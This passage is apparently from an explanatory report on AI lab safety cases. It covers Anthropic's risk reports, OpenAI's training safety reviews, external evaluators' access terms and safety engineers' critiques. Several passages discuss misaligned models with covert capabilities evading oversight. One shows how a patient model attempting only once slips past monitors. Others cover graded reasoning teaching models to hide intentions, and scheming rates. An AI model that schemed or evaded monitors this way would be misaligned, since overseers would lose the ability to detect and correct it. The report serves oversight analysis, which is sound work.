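| Unknown, severe and present only in certain situations | Low expected harm, combining likelihood and size | (included in the previous column) | Low |

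Most of these ratings depend on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. Anthropic reasons that it has seen no signs of severe misalignment, and that it would have seen some if its models were severely misaligned. If the first claim is wrong, Anthropic can't assume it would have seen those signs, and several ratings are too low for the same reason.

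Even a small chance that a model has strong covert capabilities can greatly increase the estimated risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab thinks there is a 1% chance that its model is severely misaligned and a 20% chance that safeguards would then fail, for a total risk of 0.2%. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the model has strong covert capabilities, in which case the chance of severe misalignment would be 20% and the chance that safeguards would then fail would be 80%, for a total of 16%. The overall risk is then about 1% (0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 16%), five times the first estimate.

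Anthropic also expects to catch a misaligned model because it would probably make several attempts, and monitors only have to detect one. If monitors have a 30% chance of detecting each attempt, they will catch a careless model that tries ten times about 97% of the time. But a patient model that tries only once has a 70% chance of going undetected, so this part of the argument works badly for the models that people fear most.

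Anthropic admits to some of the weak points. After the Hugging Face breach, it became less confident that severe misalignment would be obvious. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists problems the company disclosed, including grading that put pressure on models' written reasoning and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. The grading could have taught models to hide their intentions, and the unmonitored agents were a gap in the monitoring that the argument relies on. These disclosures make the "low" rating less convincing, but they make Anthropic's own report more useful, since an outsider could hardly have discovered either problem.

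### What does "very low" mean?

Anthropic gives its risk ratings in words, so readers have to decide what terms such as "significant" mean. In its 2025 trial report, it explained the rating "very low but not negligible" by adding that its models "do not pose a significant risk" of acting in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, as quoted in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

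Anthropic's "very low" and "low", like OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", could mean 1 in 100 to one reader and 1 in 100,000 to another. The change from "very low" to "low" shows that Anthropic thinks the risk went up, but not whether it rose by half or a hundredfold.

Verbal risk ratings are also hard to add up. If a company rates three separate dangers as "low" and means 1% each time, its total risk is about 3%. If four companies are in the same position, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 11%, which few people would call low.

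Nobody has the data for a precise figure, and an invented one might look more reliable than it is, which is a reason to describe the risk in words. But Anthropic could give a range, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100". This would show the uncertainty and let readers compare the estimate with the numerical limits that regulators set for factories and aircraft. It would also make the company's forecasts easier to criticise, which would help readers but might make a company reluctant to publish a range.

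### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Under OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026, teams should write a safety case earlier in a model's life, before starting a frontier reinforcement learning run, according to IT之家 (ITHome) in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Several senior people should review it, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them should be able to veto the run.

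That is a stronger check than the Preparedness Framework provides, since its advisory group can only make recommendations. But three vetoes provide less protection than they appear to, as three safeguards can, because the reviewers work for the same company, read the same document and face the same pressure to keep up with rivals. If they share a blind spot, the third reviewer will probably miss what the first two missed.

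The guidelines also make a run's managers accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants this to count in their performance reviews. This gives managers a reason to take safety seriously, but it could also encourage them to play down small incidents. Two other measures depend less on managers' motives. Training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, and staff should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

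OpenAI acknowledges that its safety cases don't yet live up to the name. According to The Indian Express, it calls them an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI behaves in new and complex ways at each level of ability. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In November OpenAI said it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

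### Outside reviewers

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the first one. It read an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 report and found, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less information for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, because they worked only from the August report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

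METR saw much more when it studied how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, which it thought the models might plausibly have crossed already.

The public can't easily judge who was right. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible worry if faster progress is part of the danger, but readers now have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing the main reasons for them.

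In September, Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access, which has turned out very differently at Anthropic and OpenAI. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe Anthropic's terms. Apollo Research published its terms with OpenAI, which Zvi quotes.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
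|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves which employees the team can speak to |
| Publication | No prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only certain kinds of information, such as customer data | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

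METR has the best terms that Anthropic offers evaluators. Evaluators on the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish. The terms also vary between projects. For METR's November study of research speed, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public.

OpenAI's other agreements are narrower than Apollo's. Transluce has only six weeks and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, although it and OpenAI plan a longer follow-up in early 2027. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and will publish some of what it learns. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's study of a single training run is "less expansive" than the survey METR had proposed.

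Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that conversations with employees "help you find your blind spots". In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI itself had given protection against blind spots as a reason for using outsiders. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

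Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Zvi objects that none of the four agreements covers an evaluator's main job, checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

The labs supply much of what their assessors need. Anthropic provides METR's team with laptops and an office, and OpenAI gives Apollo and Transluce tools and computing power. Some assessors have other ties to OpenAI. Apollo has presented research jointly with the company, and Zvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A group that depends on a lab for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it, though none of this shows that an assessor has softened a finding. OpenAI's *Our first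 phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which may reduce the problem.

OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A short delay is reasonable because attackers could exploit an unfixed weakness, but a long delay could keep the public from learning about a problem until the model has been on sale for months.

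Assessors with good access may still lack the time to review everything themselves. Mother Jones reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face breach had so much material to read in six days that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered far worse than a human researcher's. Assessors who rely on AI models to check AI models may share some of those models' blind spots.

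### What safety engineers find missing

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, who study safety at the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the practice. Their main complaint is that most of the AI safety cases they reviewed concentrate on the moment of release, when a developer argues that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Engineers in other fields start a safety case when they begin to design a system and keep it up to date until they retire it. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and the tests before its first flight are only part of the argument.

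They also lack some standard safety tools, such as a hazard log, which is a running list of known dangers and what people are doing about each. With a shared log, OpenAI might have connected the warnings that its separate teams saw before the Hugging Face breach.

Another is a named person responsible for the remaining risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites research in which OpenAI and Apollo cut scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. In an established safety case, that person would have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or reduce it further, and record why. Britain's ALARP rule would determine when they could stop reducing it.

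The labs have already addressed some of this criticism. OpenAI now writes safety cases before training, and its November account covers a model from research to public use. Anthropic updates its risk reports every few months. The comparison with aircraft is a little unfair, because engineers understand why an engine fails, whereas nobody can yet design a model so that misalignment is impossible. But that is a reason to take more care during development, and it doesn't explain the lack of a hazard log or a named owner, which any company could have.

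### Arguing towards a wanted answer

The people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the model is safe enough to release, because they have spent months on it and their company needs to sell it. Safety engineers call a safety case "paper safety" when it only approves a decision already made. Greenblatt has argued that safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development.

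Suppose that one model in five is unsafe, and that a skilled team could write a convincing safety case for 95% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones. Reading a convincing case should lower a reader's estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe from 20% to only about 17%. Independent review lowers it much further, to 5%, if the reviewers find the flaw in three-quarters of the convincing cases for unsafe models and never reject a case for a safe one.

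Defenders of safety cases say that a written argument helps because critics can challenge its specific claims, which they can't do with a bare statement that a model is safe. For example, anyone can pick out Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities and ask what happens if it is wrong. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, though most practitioners think they work.

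Anthropic's reports give the defenders some support, since a company that only wanted approval would be unlikely to raise its own risk rating or disclose a failure that lasted eleven months. But Anthropic didn't slow development broadly after raising the rating, and a reader can't tell from the word "low" how much higher the risk would have to be before it would. In other industries, reviewers often have the power to decide when a risk is too high. A nuclear regulator can refuse to let a plant operate if its safety case is poor, whereas METR and Apollo have no power to stop a release, though they can publish their objections.
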